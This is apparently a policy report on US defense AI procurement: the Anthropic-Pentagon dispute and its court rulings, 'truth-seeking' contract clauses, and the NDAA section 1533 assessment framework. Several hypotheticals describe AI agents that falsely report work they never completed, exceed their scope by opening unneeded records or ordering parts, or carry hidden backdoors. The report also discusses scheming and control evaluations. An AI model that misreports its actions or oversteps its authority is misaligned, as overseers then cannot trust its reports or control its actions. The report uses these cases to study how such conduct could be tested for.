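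OpenAI relies more on its own technical controls. It runs the models only in the cloud, operates a "safety stack" that includes classifiers, and keeps cleared engineers and alignment researchers involved. The classifiers are programs that check whether the customer's users cross the company's limits on surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The researchers might well notice an agent that misreports its work, but no published term requires them to look for one or tell the department.

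Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* reported that OpenAI staff could not identify a clause prohibiting the analysis of bulk data on Americans, and judged OpenAI's control of its safety stack to be the company's strongest argument. On March 2 OpenAI announced a new term in the agreement barring deliberate surveillance of U.S. persons, including through purchased personal data. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the department breaks the terms, but it published no remedy for the department if a model misbehaves. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 addresses termination by the government.

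### "Imperfect alignment" in the January 2026 memorandum

Hegseth's memorandum of January 9, 2026 was one of three that the department issued that day to speed up its use of AI, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the text from the Department of War (2026), Hegseth writes that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that the department must measure cycle time and adoption rates. In the memorandum's best-known sentence, he writes that the department must also accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He then orders the CDAO to create metrics of deployment speed for the seven priority projects.

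Hegseth does not define alignment. In a document about AI models, the word suggests its technical sense, which would mean he is telling officials to field models whose goals or conduct may not be fully reliable. But alignment can also mean agreement between offices and policies, and the memorandum uses related words that way. The strategy is "aligned with" the administration's AI Action Plan, and the CDAO must ensure that existing guidance "aligns with" the new directives. This sense would mean he is telling officials not to wait until every office agrees. The rest of the paragraph is about the pace of the institution and does not mention how models behave. Readers in the field would probably find the technical sense more natural, but the text is ambiguous.

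Even read in the technical sense, the sentence does not waive a test, since no public alignment requirement existed, and anyone who fields a model accepts some imperfection. But an official needs some estimate of both risks to judge that one outweighs the other, and the memorandum orders metrics for speed but none for alignment. The closest it comes is an order for benchmarks of "model objectivity" within 90 days, which concerns ideological bias in answers.

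The paragraph on removing "blockers" probably matters more for testing. Hegseth orders the elimination of blockers to data sharing, authorizations to operate, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring, among other things. The grammar is ambiguous. He wants more data sharing, so he may also want obstacles to testing removed so that tests finish sooner. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he sees the earlier items as inhibiting policies too. On either reading, the Barrier Removal Board could waive a test that exists only in department policy.

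Hegseth asked for metrics of mission impact and said that usage and impact together should mainly decide future funding. Critics have nonetheless treated the memorandum as ranking speed above everything else. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that it measures success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability or performance, which is a little too strong. However, a metric of mission impact could miss false reports, as could the outcome measures in Mystic Depot.

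The memorandum also ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July 2026. Its stated reason was that the department must use models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. Anthropic and the department had been arguing about such a policy for months when the memorandum came out.

### What Anthropic refused

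A usage policy is the part of a developer's terms that lists what customers may not do with its model. Anthropic's policy for the department was looser than its commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which uses weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved.

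When the GenAI.mil talks began, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". The company agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. From December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language.

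On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. Otherwise the department would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. By Anthropic's undisputed account, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", and did not say its models were unsafe, insecure or compromised.

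Amodei publicly refused on February 26. On the afternoon of February 27, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Formal notices followed on March 4 under two statutes. The department also canceled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, so one of the four developer relationships of 2025 ended within eight months.

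The department's case is largely about who is responsible for the use of force. Commanders and elected officials answer for it, within limits set by Congress and the courts. If a supplier adds its own limits, a private company has a say in military decisions for which it is not accountable. Someone also has to interpret the supplier's terms, possibly in the middle of an operation. Michael stated in a declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander facing an incoming attack could not wait for that call. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's conversation with a software vendor, in which the executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use, but an official could reasonably worry that the question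 had come up. Other suppliers had accepted the department's terms, which weakens the claim that no responsible company could.

Anthropic bases its case partly on its knowledge of the product. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei accepts that the department makes military decisions and that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defense, but he objects that frontier models are not yet reliable enough to power them. He says Anthropic offered to work with the department on research to improve their reliability, and the department did not accept. On surveillance, he argues that the law has not caught up with the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of any person's life at massive scale. He thinks Congress would not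 have allowed this if it had foreseen it, but it is still "lawful". He adds that the two exceptions had not, to Anthropic's knowledge, slowed the use of Claude, and that the department was free to choose another supplier.

The weapons restriction is based on a claim about what the model can do, like the maximum load in an aircraft manual, and better models could make it obsolete. Testers could in principle examine it by running the model in simulated engagements and counting wrong targets. The surveillance restriction is based on values and the state of the law, so no test result would resolve it, and a more capable model would increase Amodei's worry. The department's reply is stronger on surveillance, since legislators usually decide which lawful activities the government should give up. Anthropic could answer that a supplier may decline to sell for a purpose it considers wrong, and that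 the customer may then buy elsewhere.

Lin reduced the dispute to the same question in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, issued on March 26. Anthropic maintained that Claude was not ready for safe use in the two areas, while the department maintained that it, not a private company, must decide which functions its AI tools can safely perform.

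### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits because the department had used two statutes, and challenges under each go to a different court. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that she wrote that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about the chain of command. Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that the court weighed a contained financial risk to one company against judicial management of how the department secures AI "during an active military conflict".

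The final rulings also went in opposite directions. On August 27 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic. Lin found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process and exceeded its authority under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which defines supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei "I think we are very close here" on March 4, just after describing the company in a memorandum as hostile and an unacceptable threat. The government had also continued to discuss the use of Anthropic's newer Mythos model. She considered both facts inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

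On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It applied the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, Judge Gregory Katsas held for the majority that "manipulate" does not require a bad motive, so it was enough that Anthropic had trained Claude not to perform certain tasks. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, reasoning that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term the department considered essential. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security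 threat".

Lin's ruling struck down the broader measures, but the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' defense work. On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. It argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The administration opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). No decision on the request was found.

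### How a dispute over uses became a dispute over the model

Neither side publicly based its case on the result of an alignment evaluation. The department did not claim that Claude had failed one, and Anthropic did not claim that passing one entitled it to set limits. The department had been testing Claude models before deployment but identified no supply chain risk from the company before March 2, 2026. The change that winter was in their negotiation.

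Michael's memorandum of March 2, the four pages that justified the designation, brought the model's behavior into the dispute. He wrote that AI models are acutely vulnerable to manipulation, that Claude could drift as Anthropic introduced new data, and that a hostile company's black box could contain hidden biases or backdoors. Testers can examine these claims, but Michael cited no test results. Lin pointed out that the record did not discuss the department's own evaluations before deployment, or explain why they would miss drift or hidden bias. Undisputed evidence showed that a deployed Claude model is static and that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut it down. By August the government had largely abandoned the claim about backdoor access and argued from a lack of trust.

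The courts described Anthropic's control over the model differently. Lin found that the usage policy for the department was purely contractual and that the company had no technical means of enforcing it. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a critical defense system might "fail to engage". Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) had also reported that the limits were both in the contract and in safeguards within the model. The two descriptions can be partly reconciled, because Anthropic cannot change a model the department already has but can train the next one to refuse more. Under the 30-day rule the department would keep receiving new models, and each update would again raise the question of what the company had trained the model to do.

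A trained refusal is fairly easy to find, because testers can request the disputed task and see whether the model does it. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A hidden behavior that appears only under rare conditions is much harder to find with sample prompts. The department had reason to worry about such behavior in any supplier's model, and it conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than other black-box models.

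Refusals also complicate alignment evaluation, because the term covers the intentions of both developer and user, and the two can conflict. If a commander orders a lawful action that the developer trained the model to refuse, a refusal is aligned with the developer and misaligned with the commander. A tester can count refusals but can't score them until someone decides whose intention takes priority. Under the "any lawful use" clause, the department's intention does. The clause doesn't guarantee that the model will carry out the user's intention faithfully, which a test of honesty or scope would examine.

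One of Anthropic's arguments in the negotiations concerned the model's conduct. The company warned that using Claude for mass surveillance could lead to "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". An agent that gathers more than its user asked for has exceeded its scope, even if the user's purpose is lawful. The department could have tested for this without conceding anything about who decides permitted uses. A tester would give the agent a lawful search on one foreign target, plant records of Americans in the database, and count how many it opened unnecessarily. No public sign was found that either side proposed such a test.

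The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" could make developers more cautious about training limits into models for the department. According to the petition, the majority took the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which seems to describe nearly all training, including training an agent not to open files outside its authority. A limit that the department wants is unlikely to lead to a designation, and the majority stressed Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. But a developer unsure whether officials will welcome a safeguard now has a reason to ask first or leave it out. The department could reduce that uncertainty by stating in its contracts which refusals it wants and testing for them. Honesty should be the easiest property to agree on, because neither commanders nor developers want an agent that reports searches it never ran.

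## "Truth-seeking" clauses in AI contracts

In October 2026 the Pentagon gave its contracting officials standard language requiring the models they buy to be "truth-seeking". Of the department's public contracting rules found, this is the closest to an honesty requirement. The wording comes from a presidential order against political bias, and it applies more readily to a model's wrong answers than to an agent's false account of its own work.

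### From the executive order to the contract templates

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on July 23, 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), tells agency heads to buy only language models developed in accordance with two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to respond truthfully to "user prompts seeking factual information or analysis". They must also prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

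The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan and not to slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

Trump also ordered agencies to write compliance into each new contract for a language model. If a vendor breaks the terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable period, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor the cost of removing the model. Trump gave the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 120 days to issue detailed guidance. Its director, Russell Vought, issued it three weeks late, on December 11, as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought,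 2025). Vought kept both definitions but dropped the words "such as DEI". He told agencies to update their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026, and to give users a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

The Department of Energy's *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) put the memorandum into effect there in May. The Pentagon's guidance came on October 20, more than seven months after Vought's deadline. John Tenaglia, the principal director for Defense Pricing, Contracting, and Acquisition Policy, sent it to the military departments, defense agencies and several commands with three attachments. According to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026), the office that needs the model uses the first attachment to choose which information to demand, the second is solicitation language that tells vendors what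 documents to submit, and the third is contract language for the part of the contract that describes the work. MeriTalk reports that the guidance sets no department-wide deadline of its own.

### Documents, scores and complaints

Under Vought's memorandum, an agency must request at least four things from a vendor offering a language model:

- an acceptable use policy, in which the developer distinguishes appropriate from inappropriate uses;
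- a model, system or data card;
- resources for users, such as tutorials or developer guides;
- a way for users to send feedback on outputs that violate the principles, for which a general inbox may be enough.

MeriTalk lists the same four items among those the Pentagon may require. The acceptable use policy is the kind of document the department and Anthropic disagreed over. The system card is more useful for judging honesty, but Vought says only that such cards often include benchmark scores and does not name a test they must report. A vendor could therefore meet the minimum with a card that has no honesty result.

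An agency may ask for more, depending on how it plans to use the model. Vought's optional list includes training steps that affect factual accuracy, system prompts, content filters, red-teaming for bias, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. It also includes the vendor's benchmark scores for "bias, helpfulness, honesty, or accuracy" on ambiguous and straightforward questions. Neither the order nor the memorandum mentions measuring honesty anywhere else, and neither sets a minimum score. The vendor runs the test, and the word "or" would let it submit an accuracy score instead of an honesty score. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* reported that vendors had to measure and disclose political bias, but the memorandum makes those results optional too.

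Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticized the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Vought told agencies to modify those contracts "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them. An agency with a long contract could therefore use a model for some time without the new terms.

The documents can also go out of date, especially under the department's 30-day rule for new models. Vought suggests that agencies consider asking for new disclosures when a vendor adds features or components to a model, but does not require it.

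The civilian side of government has gone further toward measuring models. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, issued a clause in September 2026. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the government reserves the right to run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors, and can suspend its use at any time. Neither Harper nor MeriTalk reports a similar right in the Pentagon's templates. In their accounts, the vendor has to supply documents and answer complaints, but the templates don't require anyone to measure the model.

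In January, Hegseth ordered "model objectivity" benchmarks and made them a "primary procurement criterion", so they could add a measurement. The R Street Institute's *Tech leader* quotes a critic who called his 90-day schedule "unrealistic for such a fundamentally difficult challenge". The order appears in a passage about truthful responses to user prompts, so the benchmarks would probably score a model's answers, not an agent's reports of its work.

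The guidance provides a formal process for handling user complaints. The contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice of an apparent violation, according to MeriTalk, though its response could be a denial. The guidance also treats compliance as a material term of the contract, meaning that a breach can justify ending the contract. Vought's memorandum recommends this so that an agency can terminate for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The provisions extend to subcontractors that help supply the AI.

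### Which purchases the clause covers

Trump's order told OMB to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems. Vought exempted all of them from the memorandum's requirements but encouraged agencies to follow it where practicable. The definition in 44 U.S.C. 3552 includes systems used for intelligence activities or the command of military forces, systems that are part of a weapon, and systems that hold classified information. It generally leaves out routine administrative systems such as payroll.

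The exemption therefore covers the intelligence agent that lists searches it never ran, and the models that eight companies agreed to supply for classified networks. A chatbot that helps with personnel paperwork on an unclassified network would normally have to meet the requirements. Neither Harper nor MeriTalk reports how Tenaglia's guidance treats national security systems, so the Pentagon may or may not have extended the language to them.

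Vought justifies the exemption by saying that other policies govern these systems. The policies he names include DoD Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, and the department's strategy for Responsible AI, its program for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published six days before Tenaglia's guidance, found that the CDAO faced workforce and collaboration problems in carrying out that program and recommended that it define who is responsible for what. In a January speech quoted by LexBlog, Hegseth had defined responsible AI in terms closer to the executive order, as "objectively truthful AI capabilities employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department.

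A separate provision in the defense act of December 2025, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, applies only to the intelligence community. It requires the community's chief AI officer to set testing standards in proportion to risk, including benchmarks for "trustworthiness", and standards for secure environments in which agencies can test models before buying them. The common uses it names are machine translation, object detection and object recognition, none of which involves an agent reporting on its own work. The officer could include an honesty test under trustworthiness.

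Other transaction agreements are a further gap. The executive order requires the terms in "each Federal contract for an LLM", and Vought's memorandum applies to procurement solicitations and orders. Neither mentions other transactions, so a vendor with a prototype agreement like OpenAI's could argue that the mandate does not apply. The department could still negotiate the same terms.

Even where the mandate applies, components such as the Army or a defense agency can tailor the language to the context and risk of each purchase. Tenaglia wrote that compliance with the order and the OMB memorandum is mandatory, so a component can't drop the principles from a covered contract. MeriTalk reports that officials may adjust the provisions on documentation and enforcement. They could presumably change the 15-day period, since neither the order nor Vought's memorandum contains it. The four minimum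 documents are harder to drop than material status, because Vought used "must" for the documents and "should" for material status.

### A false fact and a false report

Suppose an Army maintenance office buys a model for unclassified work under the new terms. A mechanic asks how long an unopened tin of sealant stays usable, and the model answers 36 months. The manufacturer's data sheet gives 24. The mechanic asked for factual information, so the truth-seeking principle applies, and anyone with the data sheet can show that the answer is wrong. The office can send a written notice, and the vendor has three working weeks to respond, perhaps by connecting the model to the data sheets. If the vendor refuses to act, the office has grounds to terminate the contract.

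It is less clear that one wrong answer breaks the contract. All language models make mistakes, and the executive order told OMB to account for technical limitations. The published accounts give no error rate above which a model stops being "truthful". "Truthful" is also ambiguous, because someone who sincerely repeats an outdated figure is mistaken but not dishonest. The office would have a better case if the model had found two conflicting figures and given one without mentioning the other, because the principle requires models to acknowledge uncertainty.

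The office then tells the model, now working as an agent, to check 40 spare parts against a recall list and file a report. The connection fails after 25 parts, but the agent reports that it checked all 40 and found no recalls. If none of the other 15 parts is on the list, the report is accurate about the parts and false only about what the agent did.

The truth-seeking principle fits this case poorly. The mechanic gave an instruction rather than asking a question, and historical accuracy and scientific inquiry are standards for claims about the world, not for an agent's account of its own steps. A contracting officer could argue that the check was a form of "analysis" or, more persuasively, that the agent did not acknowledge that its information was incomplete. If the mechanic then asked, "Did you check all 40?" and the agent answered yes, the principle would plainly apply, because that is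 a request for a fact. Whether the clause clearly covers the false report could therefore depend on whether the user asked a follow-up question.

Detection is probably the bigger problem. The mechanic has no reason to complain about the report, because only the execution log shows that 15 checks never ran. Vendors don't have to supply that log, and it isn't on Vought's optional list. The closest item is a product feature that makes a model cite its sources or shows where its output came from. This would help if the software built the record from the log, since the mechanic could then see that the checks never ran. If the model wrote the record, it could list checks that never happened.

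GSA's clause has a similar weakness, even though it allows tests of truthfulness. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) notes that the clause excludes metadata and logs from the outputs it treats as government data, so an agency that wanted an agent's logs would probably have to negotiate for them separately.

An agent that exceeds its authority might not violate either principle. If it ordered replacement parts without permission and then accurately reported the order, it would still have been truthful and politically neutral. Both principles concern what a model tells its users, so the office would need another contract term to cover unauthorized purchases.

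### The case for the clauses and the objections

The argument for the clauses begins with the government's role as a customer. In the executive order, Trump accepts that the government should hesitate to regulate private AI models but argues that it has an obligation not to buy ones that sacrifice truthfulness to ideology. One of his examples is an image model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings because its developer had trained it to prioritize diversity. This is a real concern for a defense buyer whatever its politics, because a developer's training choices can distort a model's output in ways that a user can't see, and an analyst may act on the result.

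The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty is also useful outside politics. Vought notes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarizes cybersecurity incidents. The burden on developers is fairly light because they can meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing system prompts or evaluations, and agencies should avoid asking for model weights where practicable. The clauses also include a complaint process and a remedy, which the Pentagon's own test instruments lack.

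Critics object that the principles are political. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and its coalition partners opposed including them in GSA's draft clause, arguing that undefined terms would give the government wide discretion over which models comply. They said this could lead to political abuse and pressure developers to change their models to suit an administration. Trump's remark when he signed the order that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" gives the critics some support (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). The order defines DEI to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism, and it gives no example of bias from the political right. An official could treat a disputed claim about discrimination as a violation.

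Letting vendors comply through disclosure reduces this risk, as does Vought's removal of "such as DEI", but an official still decides which outputs to challenge. For intelligence agencies, Congress specified that the new testing rules do not authorize anyone to direct a vendor to make a model favor a viewpoint. Neither published account of the Pentagon's guidance mentions a similar limit.

The clauses' vagueness could be a problem even when officials have no political motive. *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) reported that officials could apply the Pentagon's broad language unevenly and that it could deter smaller, nontraditional contractors. One office might send a notice for every error, while another buying the same model sends none. Large developers can more easily afford to answer notices about disputed outputs.

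GSA responded to such criticism by changing its clause. After more than 75 comments, it mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factually, and their liability for removal costs is capped at 25% of the affected order. The new clause took effect on October 19, one day before Tenaglia issued templates based on the unbiased AI principles. GSA's version is fairer to vendors, since a wrong answer is not a breach if the vendor made a reasonable effort to prevent it, but it gives the buyer less to enforce.

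A defense component could make the requirement more precise under Tenaglia's permission to tailor the language. For the maintenance agent, it could require accurate reports of which steps the agent completed and set a maximum rate of false reports on a fixed set of tasks. The vendor would also have to hand over the logs so that the office would know when to send a notice.

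## The assessment framework Congress ordered in December 2025

Tenaglia let each defense component tailor his contract language, but ten months earlier Congress had ordered a more uniform approach. Section 1533 of the yearly defense policy act, which became law on December 18, 2025, requires the department to write a single assessment framework for AI models and apply it to every major AI system by January 1, 2028 (U.S. Congress, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*, 2025). The framework may cover honesty, goal stability and the conduct of agents, but Congress did not require it to. The same act orders security rules for AI that contractors will have to follow, but no such rules for AI behavior.

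### What the framework must contain

The plan predates Hegseth's memorandum on speed. In July 2025 the Senate Armed Services Committee's bill already put the department's AI chief in charge of setting up a cross-functional team, which draws people from several offices to do one job (Maher 2025, *Senate authorizers tell DOD to plan better to leverage AI*). Under the final act, the head of the CDAO leads the team. The other members come from the AI, information technology, research and purchasing offices of the department and the services, and from the combatant commands and the Joint Staff. The operational test office is not on the list, although the Secretary may add it.

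Congress wanted the team to help the department evaluate models and also to enable their "rapid development or procurement". The framework must include:

- standards for the performance of models;
- requirements for documenting how developers built them;
- testing procedures;
- compliance with ethical principles on the use of models;
- methods of assessment, and time periods for validating models;
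- security and compliance requirements, including those of FedRAMP, the government's approval program for cloud services;
- procedures for relying on assessments by other executive agencies;
- any other elements the team considers appropriate.

Officials could write an honesty score into the performance standards, but "performance" usually means how well a model does its task. A standard based on finished tasks could reward a false report, as the scoring did in the return-label test.

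The documentation requirement concerns a model's development, so a system card might satisfy it, but an honesty test needs logs of what an agent did in use. The testing procedures are more open because Congress did not list what they should test.

The ethical principles look more promising. Congress did not name them, but it presumably meant the five that the department adopted in 2020. In *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for deceptive behavior, interprets "reliable" to mean that a model does its intended job without undesirable behavior, and "governable" to mean that people can shut it off if it misbehaves. Under this interpretation, a false report from a model counts against its reliability. A tester could check governability by ordering an agent to stop halfway through a task and reading the log to see whether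 it did.

The principles have little force inside the department, however. In 2021 it turned them into six tenets of Responsible AI. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's October review, said the tenets come from a memorandum and are "not a department instruction", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). When GAO surveyed officials on ten AI projects, four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. GAO also notes that the January 2026 strategy ties Responsible AI to the removal of suppliers' usage limits, which is changing the term's meaning. By the time the team finishes, compliance with ethical principles could mean something quite different from what Apollo Research has in mind.

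The Pentagon could also count another agency's honesty test toward its own framework, such as a CAISI test for deception, under the procedures for relying on other agencies' work. Those procedures cover only executive agencies, so they do not extend to a developer's system card or a private evaluator's test.

Congress set no pass mark for any of these elements. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, find this understandable because thresholds written into a statute go out of date and are hard to change. They are more critical of undefined terms such as "governance structures". Congress also did not ask for a list of prohibited or high-risk uses like the one in the Biden administration's framework for national security AI, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*.

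The act also sets no consequence for a poor result. The Secretary must assess major systems and brief the congressional defense committees, but he can keep using a system that does poorly. For models the department has not yet bought, the team writes only "guidelines". *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by the advocacy group ARI, describes the resulting requirements as mandatory. The assessments are mandatory, but section 1533 does not require the department to reject a model that scores poorly.

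### How the team could add an honesty test

The last item on the list lets the team add an honesty test without going back to Congress. The team must also identify assessment levels according to the risk of a model's final use, which would help it decide where to apply such a test. It could require little of a chatbot that explains leave forms and much more of the intelligence agent that lists its own searches.

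Apollo Research recommends that the department test models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims their users did not give them. It also recommends control evaluations, which check whether safeguards would hold even if a model worked against them. Officials would compare the results with failure rates fixed in advance in the test and evaluation master plan, the document that sets out a program's trials. Apollo does this kind of evaluation, so it has an interest in the proposal. But fixing the rates in advance would supply the pass mark that section 1533 lacks and make a poor result harder for officials to excuse afterward.

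For the intelligence agent, the team might allow at most 1% of reports to claim a search that isn't in the log. A tester could check this with about 300 logged runs. An agent that misreports 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of producing no false reports in 300 independent runs, so a clean record would be fairly strong evidence that the true rate is lower. That evidence would apply only to tasks like those in the test, and it could be weaker if the agent recognized that it was being tested.

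The team may well not use this power, because its leader also has to meet Hegseth's 30-day rule and every additional test makes that harder. Congress also put the same official in charge of department-wide guidance on commercial AI models, including those from OpenAI, Google and the other frontier developers. Other offices may have more freedom to set standards. By January 1, 2027, the Secretary must name organizations to lead on AI in particular areas, based partly on their ability to set assessment standards. An intelligence office in that role could write an honesty standard for its own area even if the team wrote none for the whole department.

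### Which systems count as major

The duty to assess applies only to a "major artificial intelligence system", which must meet three conditions. It must be part of, or materially affect, an information system that the department rates as high-impact or whose compromise would do serious harm. At least 500 people in the department must use it each year. It must support military operations, training or planning, or ordinary functions such as personnel management. Congress excluded systems that the department uses solely for research, development, testing or evaluation and has not deployed operationally.

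GenAI.mil far exceeds the 500-user minimum. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in September that up to 2 million people a week were using it, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. It probably meets the other two conditions as well. But Congress did not define "system," so the word could mean the platform or each of the hundreds of thousands of agents that people have deployed on it. If it means the platform, one assessment could cover GenAI.mil without anyone examining what a particular agent can open or change. If it means each agent, most of them presumably have too few users to meet the minimum.

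Some much more powerful agents would fall outside either reading. Suppose a combatant command gives 40 network defenders an agent that can read logs on a classified network, change firewall settings and disable accounts. If each of them gives it 50 tasks a day for 250 days, it performs half a million tasks a year. After a false alarm, it could report that it had restored every account it disabled when it had restored only some, and an officer might be locked out during an operation. Section 1533 doesn't require anyone to assess this agent, because it has only 40 users, but a chatbot that 600 clerks each open once a year would meet the user floor.

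The research exclusion could also keep the same agent out, because the agent is in testing and not in use while the command tries it on a copy of the network. The exclusion is sensible, since a program cannot finish assessing something that engineers are still building. It should end once the agent moves to the live network, but the office running the trial will probably decide whether the agent is still being tested. The boundary is especially unclear for prototypes, since many do real work before the trial is over.

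There is a reasonable case for setting a minimum number of users, which is simple to count. The department reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, according to GAO, and it has few people to assess them. But Basumallik and colleagues think it plausible that only a small number of people will have access to some of the most powerful systems, and want Congress to ask how the department will assess those. A threshold based on what an agent has permission to do would include the network agent and exclude the clerks' chatbot, though officials would have to check permissions as well as count accounts.

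The team's other duties do not depend on a minimum number of users. Its framework must be for models "currently used" by the department, so a program office could voluntarily apply it to a system with few users. Basumallik and colleagues find it unclear how far the framework governs systems not classed as major.

### Deadlines and progress

Section 1533 allows nearly eighteen months after enactment to finish the framework and another seven months to complete the assessments. The dates below include those from three neighboring sections of the act that also deal with AI.

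| Due | Duty | Section | Must the department publish it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1, 2026 | Set up a steering committee on advanced AI | 1535 | No |
| June 1, 2026 | Set up the assessment team | 1533 | No |
| June 16, 2026 | Adopt a cybersecurity policy for AI | 1512 | No |
| June 16, 2026 | Update Congress on a security framework for AI | 1513 | No |
| August 31, 2026 | Report to Congress on AI security practices | 1512 | No |
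| January 1, 2027 | Name the lead organization for each area | 1533 | No |
| January 31, 2027 | Report the steering committee's findings | 1535 | Yes, the unclassified part |
| June 1, 2027 | Finish the assessment framework | 1533 | No |
| January 1, 2028 | Finish assessing major systems | 1533 | No |

Developers release models much faster than this. A company releasing a model every three months would release five or six between the act's signing and the date for the framework, and each release would make the previous assessment out of date. The team can address this through the time periods for validating models, for example by making an assessment expire whenever the vendor replaces the model. It would then need tests that run quickly and repeatedly, which the Defense Innovation Unit asked for in Mystic Depot. Public accounts of that solicitation do not connect it to section 1533, but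 a finished harness could supply the framework's testing procedures.

Basumallik and colleagues accept that Congress sometimes gives agencies unrealistically short deadlines, and that the team has a hard job. They worry more that faster orders will overtake the team's work. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the department 120 days to update its purchasing for rapid adoption of new models, and they could not tell whether that update would reflect the team's guidelines.

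Open sources contain no public announcement of the team by the department. This is weak evidence that the department missed the June 2026 deadline, because Congress asked it only to brief the defense committees within 30 days of setting up the team. Those committees may know much more than the public does.

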